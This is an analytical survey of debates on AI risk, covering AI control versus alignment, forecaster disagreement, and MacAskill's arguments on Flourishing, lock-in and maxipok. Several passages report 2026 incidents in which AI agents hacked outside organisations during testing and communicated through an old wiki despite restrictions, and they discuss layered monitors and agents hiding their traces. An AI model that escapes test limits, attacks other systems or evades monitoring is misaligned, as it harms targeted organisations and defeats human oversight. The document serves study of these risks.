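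For biological weapons, the argument relies on the fact that an attacker with advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that suppliers can screen orders or track dangerous substances. This is reassuring only while those obstacles remain hard to overcome.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives more everyday examples. The number of smokers rose and later fell. So did collisions between cars and pedestrians in the United Kingdom, partly because of speed limits. Adaptation is sometimes spontaneous, but it usually takes planning and effort. It can also take a long time. Smoking killed millions of people before the habit declined, so a harm that a society recovers from can still be permanent for its victims.

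Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and they describe the US government as poor at the legislation, funding and coordination that better defences require. They are optimistic about what societies could do, but they don't claim that the necessary effort will happen by itself, which makes their view weaker as a forecast.

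### What makes a series of harms recoverable

Recovery takes time, and a series of harms is much less dangerous if repairs finish before the next one arrives. In a simple model, each harmful event destroys 20% of a society's remaining capacity to run its hospitals, courts and power supply. Repairs then close half of the gap to full capacity every year. If g is the share of the gap that repairs close between one event and the next, capacity eventually settles at this level just before each event:

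capacity = g / (g + 0.2 − 0.2g)

| Time between events | Share of the gap closed | Capacity before each event | Capacity after each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 97% | 99% | 79% |
| One year | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| One month | 6% | 23% | 18% |

The events are equally severe in all three rows. With five years between them, the society recovers almost completely after each one. With one month between them, it never recovers, even though no single event would have ruined it.

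The model assumes that no event is big enough to prevent recovery, and that the means of repair survive the damage. After an earthquake, engineers and supplies come from regions that are still intact. If an attack disables power, communications and transport in every region at once, nobody can help. Recovery also requires people to be able to remove the cause of the harm or learn to live with it, which they probably couldn't do after the correlated automation failure that Christiano describes.

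When these conditions hold, the long future loses very little. If civilisation could otherwise continue for a million years at a constant level, a catastrophe that destroyed a century's worth of value would remove one part in 10,000 of the total. Even if hundreds of millions of people died, the fraction of value retained would be close to what it would have been without the catastrophe. But a temporary harm can have permanent effects. If a cyberattack cut off electricity for up to a month, a government might take emergency powers and never give them up, permanently reducing political freedom.

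### Control at many points

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI control without alignment was possible and didn't seem particularly hard. They use "control" to mean measures outside an AI system, such as limited permissions, monitoring and human approval, that are meant to work even if alignment fails.

Several weak barriers can add up to a strong one. Suppose an AI agent attempts a fraud that must get past its developer's monitor, its employer's permission system, the target's security and a bank's checks. If each barrier stops 80% of attempts and they fail independently, only 0.16% of attempts succeed (0.2⁴), or 1,600 in a million. If all four run on the same AI model and miss the same attempts, 200,000 succeed. Police and banks could clean up after 1,600 frauds, but even one engineered pandemic might be too many.

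Requiring human approval also offers little protection if an AI can persuade the person to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique written a year later, disputes both predictions.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*. All five agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. Those three accept that control can manage weaker systems, but expect it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

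### The limits of the forecast

The joint statement also defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if it arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would need long experience of the real world. High test scores wouldn't refute this view, since they expected AI to match experts on most existing tests within a few years.

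Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such AI is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they expect before it arrives, and say the world after it is too far off to plan for. They grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also present their picture as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. A reader could accept it as the median and still see a 20% chance of something far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Suppose there is an 85% chance that they are right and AI's harms reduce the future's value by 1%, and a 15% chance that they are wrong and half of the value is lost on average. The expected loss is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 8.4%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that they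 are wrong.

### What the authors changed in 2026

Narayanan told a World Bank conference, in slides based on the 2025 essay, that society had work to do on catastrophic risks but was on track. After AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026, he and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities could be, and so how fast it might improve at cyberattacks.

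The admission about testing weakens the original argument most, because these agents caused harm before their developers had released them to anyone. Slow adoption was meant to give people time to act before a capability causes harm, but a delay of years in hospitals and offices does not protect against a system that escapes from a laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor now say that existing control methods would have prevented the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. They would still spend additional money on control before alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

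They also claim that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence against the idea that the first misbehaving AI will be unbeatable. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because investigators can describe only the agents they catch, and the public record would look much the same if a few systems had hidden their behaviour well.

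### Replies from the other camps

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he rejects their view of the risks. They report that he thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because even its developers don't know about its dangers until they emerge. The AI Futures Project also objects to setting some dangers aside as speculative, and says control is not enough without alignment.

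Another weakness of the historical comparison is that earlier technologies, such as cars, didn't pursue goals or look for ways around restrictions. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, communicated through an old wiki website despite restrictions meant to stop them. Computer worms are the closest precedent because they spread without further instructions from their makers, but an ordinary worm keeps trying the same methods after defenders have blocked them, whereas a capable agent can try others. The success of past repairs is therefore good evidence about crime and accidents involving AI, but much weaker evidence about AI that adapts to the repairs.

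Those who fear a gradual loss of control make a different objection, that AI will weaken the courts, regulators, newspapers and voters that repair the damage. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both expect this. In the model with one event a year, capacity settles at 83%. If each event also makes the next round of repairs a tenth less effective, capacity after three events is 81% instead of 84%, a difference observers could easily miss. It falls to 60% after ten events and 33% after twenty. Past recoveries would then be a poor guide to future ones, because each event would have reduced the ability to recover.

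Narayanan and Kapoor have part of an answer, since they rely on many institutions rather than one. Some may get stronger while others weaken, as computer security improved after the worm attacks. Whether AI's harms strengthen institutions or exhaust them probably depends on how large and frequent the harms are, and we can't settle the question from past technologies.

### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

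In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either sceptical or concerned about AI risk, to find out why they disagreed. It had already found large differences between specialists and general forecasters in a tournament the year before, according to its full report. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the new project. The concerned group consisted of specialists, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

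They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, here meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They then looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds, argued with one another, and gave their estimates again.

| Median estimate | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
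| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to a question like this to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

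The table's two rows differ in the outcomes they cover as well as their time limits. The second row looks like near-agreement, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights sceptics who see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. But "severe negative effects" include a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, as well as extinction, and some of those outcomes would be recoverable.

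If the sceptics' 0.12% reflected a constant yearly risk from 2023 to 2100, the same yearly risk would add up to only about 1.5% over a thousand years. The longer period alone therefore can't explain their 30%. They must also have expected the danger to grow after 2100, had milder outcomes in mind, or both, and the published medians don't show which. A sceptic who expects a catastrophe in 2400 disagrees with the concerned group mostly about dates, while one who expects a terrible century followed by recovery disagrees about whether the loss would be permanent. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it describes the two positions better than it shows how common they are.

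### Familiarity with the arguments

AI experts also disagree with each other. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them about their familiarity with AI safety ideas, their objections, and their reactions to AI safety arguments. The experts fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and the other sees it as an agent that people can't control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the first view to low estimates of the risk and the second to high estimates.

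In Field's sample, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They could agree with this whether or not they thought such a catastrophe would be recoverable. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

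Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments partly explains the lack of concern. But the lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who already find a danger implausible have less reason to read about it than people who fear it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain the most developed version of the sceptical case, since Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cites, in its first footnote, the 2012 paper in which Bostrom set out instrumental convergence.

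## How much value could be lost without a catastrophe

Even if people keep AI under control and avoid every catastrophe, the long-term future could still be far worse than it might have been. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in "Better Futures", an essay series that Forethought published in August 2025, with two of the essays co-written by Fin Moorhouse. "Value" in these essays means the value of the long-term future, and by that measure a world where everyone is rich and content can still fall far short of what was possible.

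### Surviving and flourishing

People can improve the future by preventing a catastrophe, or by improving what happens if there isn't one. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls these two goals Surviving and Flourishing. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), he and Philip Trammell turn them into a formula:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, a future is nearly worthless if its value is within 0.001 of 0. S is the probability that, by 2100, nothing has made such a future almost certain. F is the expected value of the future, on the same scale, if nothing has done so by then. The formula leaves out catastrophes in later centuries, which MacAskill and Trammell assume nobody can affect today.

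MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but he expects the future after that to be less than 10% as good as it could be. The table uses 80% and 10%.

| Change | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| One more point of Surviving | 81% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.1 points |
| One more point of Flourishing | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 0.8 points |
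| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Slightly better futures | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |
| The best feasible future after survival | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

Raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising Surviving by one percentage point. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

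The eightfold advantage depends on counting in percentage points. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 11% improves it by a tenth. Improving Surviving by a tenth, from 80% to 88%, would raise expected value to the same 8.8%. Flourishing is therefore the better target only if raising it by one point takes less than eight times as much effort as raising Surviving by one point.

The relative value of improving Surviving or Flourishing also depends on the starting estimates. With Surviving at 99% and Flourishing at 1%, a percentage point of Flourishing is worth 99 times as much as a point of Surviving, mostly because the future that survival protects is worth so little. If MIRI's leadership is right that extinction is more than 90% likely without government action, Surviving is at most 10%. If Flourishing were 50%, a point of Surviving would then be worth at least five times as much as a point of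 Flourishing.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world in need of rescue is probably badly run in other ways. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Expected Flourishing is therefore 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95% likely to be the badly run one, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. They acknowledge that the correlation could go the other way. If a given amount of computing power can produce much more capable AI than people now think, an AI takeover is more likely, but the future people could build after preventing one is also better.

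Nobody can measure Flourishing, and MacAskill's estimate of it has changed a lot. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* put it below 1%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that he moved close to 10% after hearing some of the arguments for optimism, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. The changes came from philosophical arguments about what people would do with enormous power, so the figure is much less certain than an ordinary forecast.

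### Moral errors that nobody notices

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live wonderfully happy lives on Earth and beyond. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. It's hard to see how such a world could have lost most of its potential value.

One reason for doubt is that people have often failed to notice serious wrongs around them. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. A future society could make an equally serious mistake without anyone in it complaining.

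Treating conscious digital minds as property could be a mistake that loses much of the future's value, even if their designers made them enjoy serving. But giving them full rights could also be such a mistake, because they could multiply quickly, outvote humans and direct society towards their own ends. That would be a disaster if there is something distinctively important about human values.

Theories of wellbeing also disagree more about which outcomes are good as technology improves. Today, better health helps people whether a good life consists of pleasant experiences, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship. An advanced civilisation could build minds that feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing. That might be close to the best possible future if only experience matters, but it might lose almost all of the future's potential value if friendship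 and knowledge matter too.

The size of a civilisation may also matter. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on the total view, a civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would miss nearly all of the available value. Its inhabitants would have no reason to feel the loss, because the people who would have lived elsewhere would never exist. MacAskill's low estimate of Flourishing therefore depends partly on taking demanding moral views like this one seriously.

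### Value as a product of several factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but its value is only about 0.03 (0.9⁴ × 0.05). Value was lost in the same way in the earlier example, where an AI's goals left out novelty, but here humans make the mistake.

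In their model, the scores are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The expected value of the future is then about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. An average future is thus about 6.5% as good as one at the 99.9th percentile, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that one.

The result changes if good scores can make up for bad ones. If value is the average of the five scores, the expected value is 0.5 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.87, so an average future is about 57% as good as an exceptional one. Real societies might also do well or badly on many factors at once, since a society that reasons carefully about freedom may also reason carefully about digital minds. This correlation would make very good futures more common than they are in the model.

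Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth seems to be roughly the product of many factors multiplied together, since the richest people tend to have had nearly everything go right for them. They also consider a person whose life is ideal except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that it may be much closer to an average life than to the best one. These examples make the multiplicative model plausible for some goods, but they don't show that the value of a whole civilisation works the same way.

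### How a mistake could become permanent

A society that notices a moral error can usually correct it eventually, but lock-in could prevent this. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a broad definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run form is much less uncertain after some event than before it. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, its government might later change a great deal, but which country won could still affect the rest of history.

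A government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to preserve a constitution in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control over the police and army, or designs every police and military machine to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
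4. It regularly reloads the original and uses it to check that the working copies haven't drifted.

The last step would be like asking James Madison what the US Constitution meant, instead of leaving the question to judges two centuries later. The scheme requires developers to solve alignment first, so successful alignment research could make a bad constitution last longer.

Leaders also lose power because they die. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need secret police, because a government that could design its citizens could make them loyal. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their religious or political beliefs.

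Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent even without a dictator. If star systems are easy to defend, even against much stronger attackers, whoever reaches one first could keep it indefinitely. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

People whose power is secure for a few years can use that time to secure it for longer. A world government that was sure of staying in office for ten years could use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive event could therefore happen before anyone has the technology to make power permanent.

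He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. His reasoning assumes that AGI will arrive this century and that some people will want to keep power once they have it. The second assumption is easy to believe given history, but nobody has seen an institution enforced by AGI, and the one-third figure is a personal judgement.

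### Whether anyone could improve the odds

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns tractability, or how much progress people can make with a given effort. This is why he claims only that Flourishing is about as important to work on as Surviving.

Some improvements would meet opposition. People who profit from digital workers may not want to give them rights, even if doing so would be the right choice in the long term. Rules about other star systems or the rights of AIs would probably need international agreement, whereas one laboratory can research alignment and one country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Early work could also turn out to be useless, because AI advisers may later understand the questions much better than people do today. And a new field takes years to produce results, so superintelligence might already exist by then.

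Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. The two differences would roughly cancel out, but the ranges are too wide to settle whether they do. MacAskill and Trammell's main reason for optimism is that the risk of AI takeover once looked just as hard to work on. Ten years before they wrote, they were sceptical themselves, and there were few organisations to join or fund. Dozens of organisations have since started working on the risk of AI takeover or engineered pandemics. But the growth in organisations and research doesn't prove that this work has reduced either risk.

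Nobody knows what the best future is, so MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could steer towards a near-best outcome. In viatopia, existential risk would be low, people with different moral views could flourish, and society would make major decisions slowly and keep many options open.

### The rule that only catastrophe matters

Much earlier thinking about the long term did not consider Flourishing separately. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok.

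In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi test this rule by dividing the effect of an action into two parts. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. They use four quantities:

- Px is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
- Pb is the probability of avoiding one under the baseline.
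- Kx is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and there is no existential catastrophe.
- Kb is the expected value of the future under the baseline if there is no existential catastrophe.

If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the action has an expected value of Px × Kx and the baseline has an expected value of Pb × Kb. Subtracting the baseline gives the effect of the action. Adding and subtracting Px × Kb leaves the total unchanged but separates the two parts:

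effect = PxKx − PbKb

= PxKb − PbKb + PxKx − PxKb

= (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, which MacAskill and Assadi call existential impact. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is the gain from improving the future that follows if no catastrophe occurs, which they call trajectory impact. Maxipok is a good guide if the actions that do the most good overall also do nearly the most good through existential impact.

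The strong world government in the earlier example, which removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation 5% less valuable for ever, could be an exception. If the future without it has a value of 1 when humanity survives, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

effect = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government lowers expected value by four points, although maxipok favours it. If the original risk of extinction had been 10%, it would have raised expected value by five points. People who care mainly about those now living might accept the government even at a 1% risk, since it would prevent 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

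The result also depends on how the 5% loss occurs. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of leaving the future untouched and a 5% chance of making it worthless. Px is then 0.95, Kx is still 1, and the effect is again −0.04, but all of the loss comes from existential impact. Maxipok would correctly count against the government. The rule therefore gives the wrong answer here only if the future can become somewhat worse without becoming nearly worthless.

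MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that, whatever people do, the value that human-originating life adds to the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other at some high positive value. If Dichotomy is true, improving the future means making the high cluster more likely. An estimate of 10% for Flourishing is consistent with Dichotomy being true or false. Every surviving civilisation might achieve a tenth of the value of the best future, or one in ten might achieve nearly all of it while the others achieve almost nothing.

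### Would survivors converge on the best future?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet capturing objects that come close enough, while those farther away escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might likewise go on to achieve 90%.

Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who might learn what was good and not care, or might refuse to hear arguments that could change their mind. A whole society could do the same without a dictator.

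Great wealth might make people more generous. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

100,000 × ln(x) + y

where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend doing good. Another dollar spent on themselves is worth more than a dollar spent doing good until x reaches $100,000. After that, they spend everything on doing good. With an income of $200,000 they would give away half of it, and with $100 million they would give away 99.9%. Future people could be millions of times richer than people today, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how they use most of their resources.

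However, some selfish desires have no limit. Someone might want a second lifetime or a second galaxy as much as they wanted the first. Others might spend their surplus on endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. Forethought also looks at today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would earn them $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about how people with superintelligent advisers and whole galaxies would behave, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

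People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Forethought compares this to two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes that cause many moral disagreements today, but other disagreements might remain. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they could be so strange that people refuse to act on them. If no such truths exist, careful thinkers who start with different values may have no reason to reach the same conclusions. One commenter on *Beyond Existential Risk* was more hopeful, suggesting that people who want to do whatever is best, and know that they are unsure what it is, could share their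 evidence and come to agree more. That would help only to the extent that powerful people have this wish, and Forethought sees little sign that most people do.

### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also hold if there is a limit to how good things can get. Suppose value follows the function tanh(W), which rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. If one flourishing solar system makes W equal to 2, its value is about 0.96, and adding a billion more would raise the total only to almost 1. Almost any civilisation that survived and did reasonably well would therefore come close to the limit.

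A ceiling on value matches a common intuition, since few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But the ceiling can't be too low or too high. If the present world were already close to it, the long future could add little value. If it were far above anything humanity could reach, value would rise almost in proportion to scale, and scale would still matter enormously.

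To support Dichotomy, the limit must also apply to humanity's own contribution. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, and there are vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so doubling what humanity adds would still make almost twice the difference.

Bad futures are the hardest problem for this defence. A wonderful society may not be ten times as good if it is ten times as large, but a world of people in agony does seem many times worse if it has ten times as many victims. MacAskill and Assadi therefore think there is no limit to how bad a future can be. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is already close to the upper limit on value, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Human survival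 would then be bad in expectation if the worst future had more than about a one in 10²² chance of happening, and people who accepted this view might have reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

A commenter doubted that such futures are likely, except where someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat, because people who would rather die could end their own lives. But digital minds without control over their own hardware might be unable to do that. One in 10²² is also so small that even a very convincing argument could hardly justify a lower probability.

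### Uses of resources that dwarf all others

A few uses of matter and energy might be enormously better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If only experience mattered, for example, valorium might be a computer that produced as much bliss as possible from each unit of energy. They define the best uses as dwarfing the others if positive uses that fall well short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value. A civilisation that made valorium everywhere would then be worth nearly 1, and almost any other would be worth close to 0.

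How much value could be lost depends on how much better the best uses of matter are than the ones future people are likely to choose. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless isn't enough to show that the loss would be large. Most possible arrangements of metal don't make a working car either, but car companies still manage to produce working cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests pleasure does too.

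MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with a gamble that offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. The gamble would be worth taking if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than those moments. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would find the guarantee better, or at least not clearly worse. But human brains didn't evolve for joy, and people may be unable to imagine what other minds could feel.

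MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, a more cautious position than that of *No Easy Eutopia*, in which Moorhouse and MacAskill found it likely that a few uses of resources would be far better than most. That claim supports a low estimate of Flourishing, but it also implies a future closer to Dichotomy, because a civilisation that missed the best uses would achieve very little. MacAskill needs some reason to expect futures of intermediate value if he is to hold both that Flourishing is low and that people can improve it gradually.

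### Dividing the universe

His reason is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. If groups that make valorium control 30% of all resources and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3. Slightly increasing the valorium-making groups' share would make the future slightly more valuable, without preventing any existential catastrophe.

A commenter argued that division could have the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 groups each control an equal share, and each has an independent 10% chance of using it in the best way. The proportion used in the best way would almost always be between about 7% and 13%. Surviving futures would therefore have similar value, so surviving until the division would matter most. However, raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would still increase the expected value by a tenth. The objection is therefore strongest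 as a point about tractability, since a thousand separate groups would be hard to influence.

Groups could also gain by trading. If most people wanted only a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get almost everything they wanted. But Forethought warns that bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extort resources from someone who does. If bad things count for much more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

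### Being unsure whether Dichotomy is true

MacAskill and Assadi's other general reply is that nobody should be very confident about any of this. If someone gives some weight to the view that futures fall into two clusters and some to the view that they are spread out, the combined forecast includes many futures in between.

The world government example shows how confident in Dichotomy a defender of maxipok would need to be. Suppose the government does no lasting harm if Dichotomy is true, but makes the future 5% less valuable if Dichotomy is false. The expected loss is then 5% times the probability that Dichotomy is false, while the gain from preventing extinction is still 1%. The government is therefore worth having only if the probability that Dichotomy is true is above 80%.

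This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best future were 100 times better on the view that includes Dichotomy, that view would dominate the decision even at a probability of 50%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that philosophers have no agreed way to compare value between moral theories. Giving a theory extra weight because it assigns more value to the best future also has no natural stopping point, since another theory could assign 100 times more still and would then dominate unless it were at least 100 times less likely. Their reply weakens the case for basing the decision on the most extreme theory, but it doesn't show that the stakes are equal.

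### Whether the effects would wash out

Maxipok could be a good rule even without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually fade. For example, empires have fallen, religions have changed and dictators have died. On this view, attempts to improve the values or laws of the far future would have no predictable effect after enough time, but extinction would still be permanent.

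MacAskill and Assadi reply that this objection supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If AIs killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, a civilisation with human origins would still exist. Anyone who thinks that preventing this would improve the far future must believe in a lasting difference between how much value humans and AIs would create. They have then already accepted that events this century can affect the quality of the far future.

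Forethought adds that even human extinction might matter less than it seems. MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that this part of the universe would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing human extinction would then have about a quarter of the long-term value it is usually given, though the deaths of everyone now living would be just as great a loss. These probabilities are guesses about events that nobody has observed.

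Past change also doesn't prove that change will continue. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. He gives AGI and space settlement as reasons to expect human history to settle too.

A commenter replied that an AGI with fixed values would still learn. New evidence could change its plans, and experience could change how it understood words such as "freedom", so its values could shift even if its constitution stayed the same. A rational AI might also sometimes act at random, and over a long enough time one such action could create a way out. Storing the original AGI protects against some of this drift. But an original that never learned anything might not understand the disputes it had to settle thousands of years later, and updating it would bring back the risk of drift.

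Even a temporary lock-in can matter a great deal. If a mistake halves the value of civilisation for the first 10% of its existence, and civilisation is otherwise equally good throughout, the mistake destroys 5% of its total value, as much as the permanent harm in the world government example.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some commenters objected that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, and one commenter thought it made little sense to call it false, because a rule of thumb can give the wrong answer in an invented case and still be useful. The better test is how often it leads to good decisions, compared with other rules people might realistically follow.

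The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy: most lock-ins that would predictably make the future worse might leave it less than 10% as good as it would have been. If so, they would count as existential catastrophes, and people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The commenter accepted that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that wastes the other. This weaker claim avoids many of the objections to Dichotomy, but nobody has shown that it is true.

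MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks and questions such as who gets to settle other star systems. This focus is harder to apply than maxipok, because people would have to estimate effects on the far future that are much less obvious than those of extinction. The commenter objected that finding some actions better than those maxipok favours doesn't show that people who looked for such actions would do better overall.

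Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. MacAskill's viatopia avoids part of this difficulty. Rival governments could agree to postpone claims on other star systems, or to make treaties expire unless renewed, without agreeing on what the best future would be.

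## What experts estimate, and how to turn it into a fraction of value

MacAskill's estimate of Flourishing is a fraction of value. Nearly all the other published figures about AI catastrophe are probabilities that something bad will happen, and don't measure how much value would remain if it did. Subtracting the probability of catastrophe from 100% gives the expected fraction of value retained only if a catastrophe leaves nothing and every other future is as good as possible. In that case, a 25% chance of catastrophe means an expected retained fraction of 75%. If a catastrophe still leaves nothing but other futures are only 10% as good as possible, as in MacAskill's illustration in *Better Futures* (2025), the expected fraction is 7.5%.

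Many people who expect superintelligent AI assume something close to the special case. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view among them that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing" and depend on whether developers solve alignment. People with that view have little reason to ask about anything except the probability of catastrophe, which may be why surveys seldom cover anything else.

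### How much less is "drastically less"

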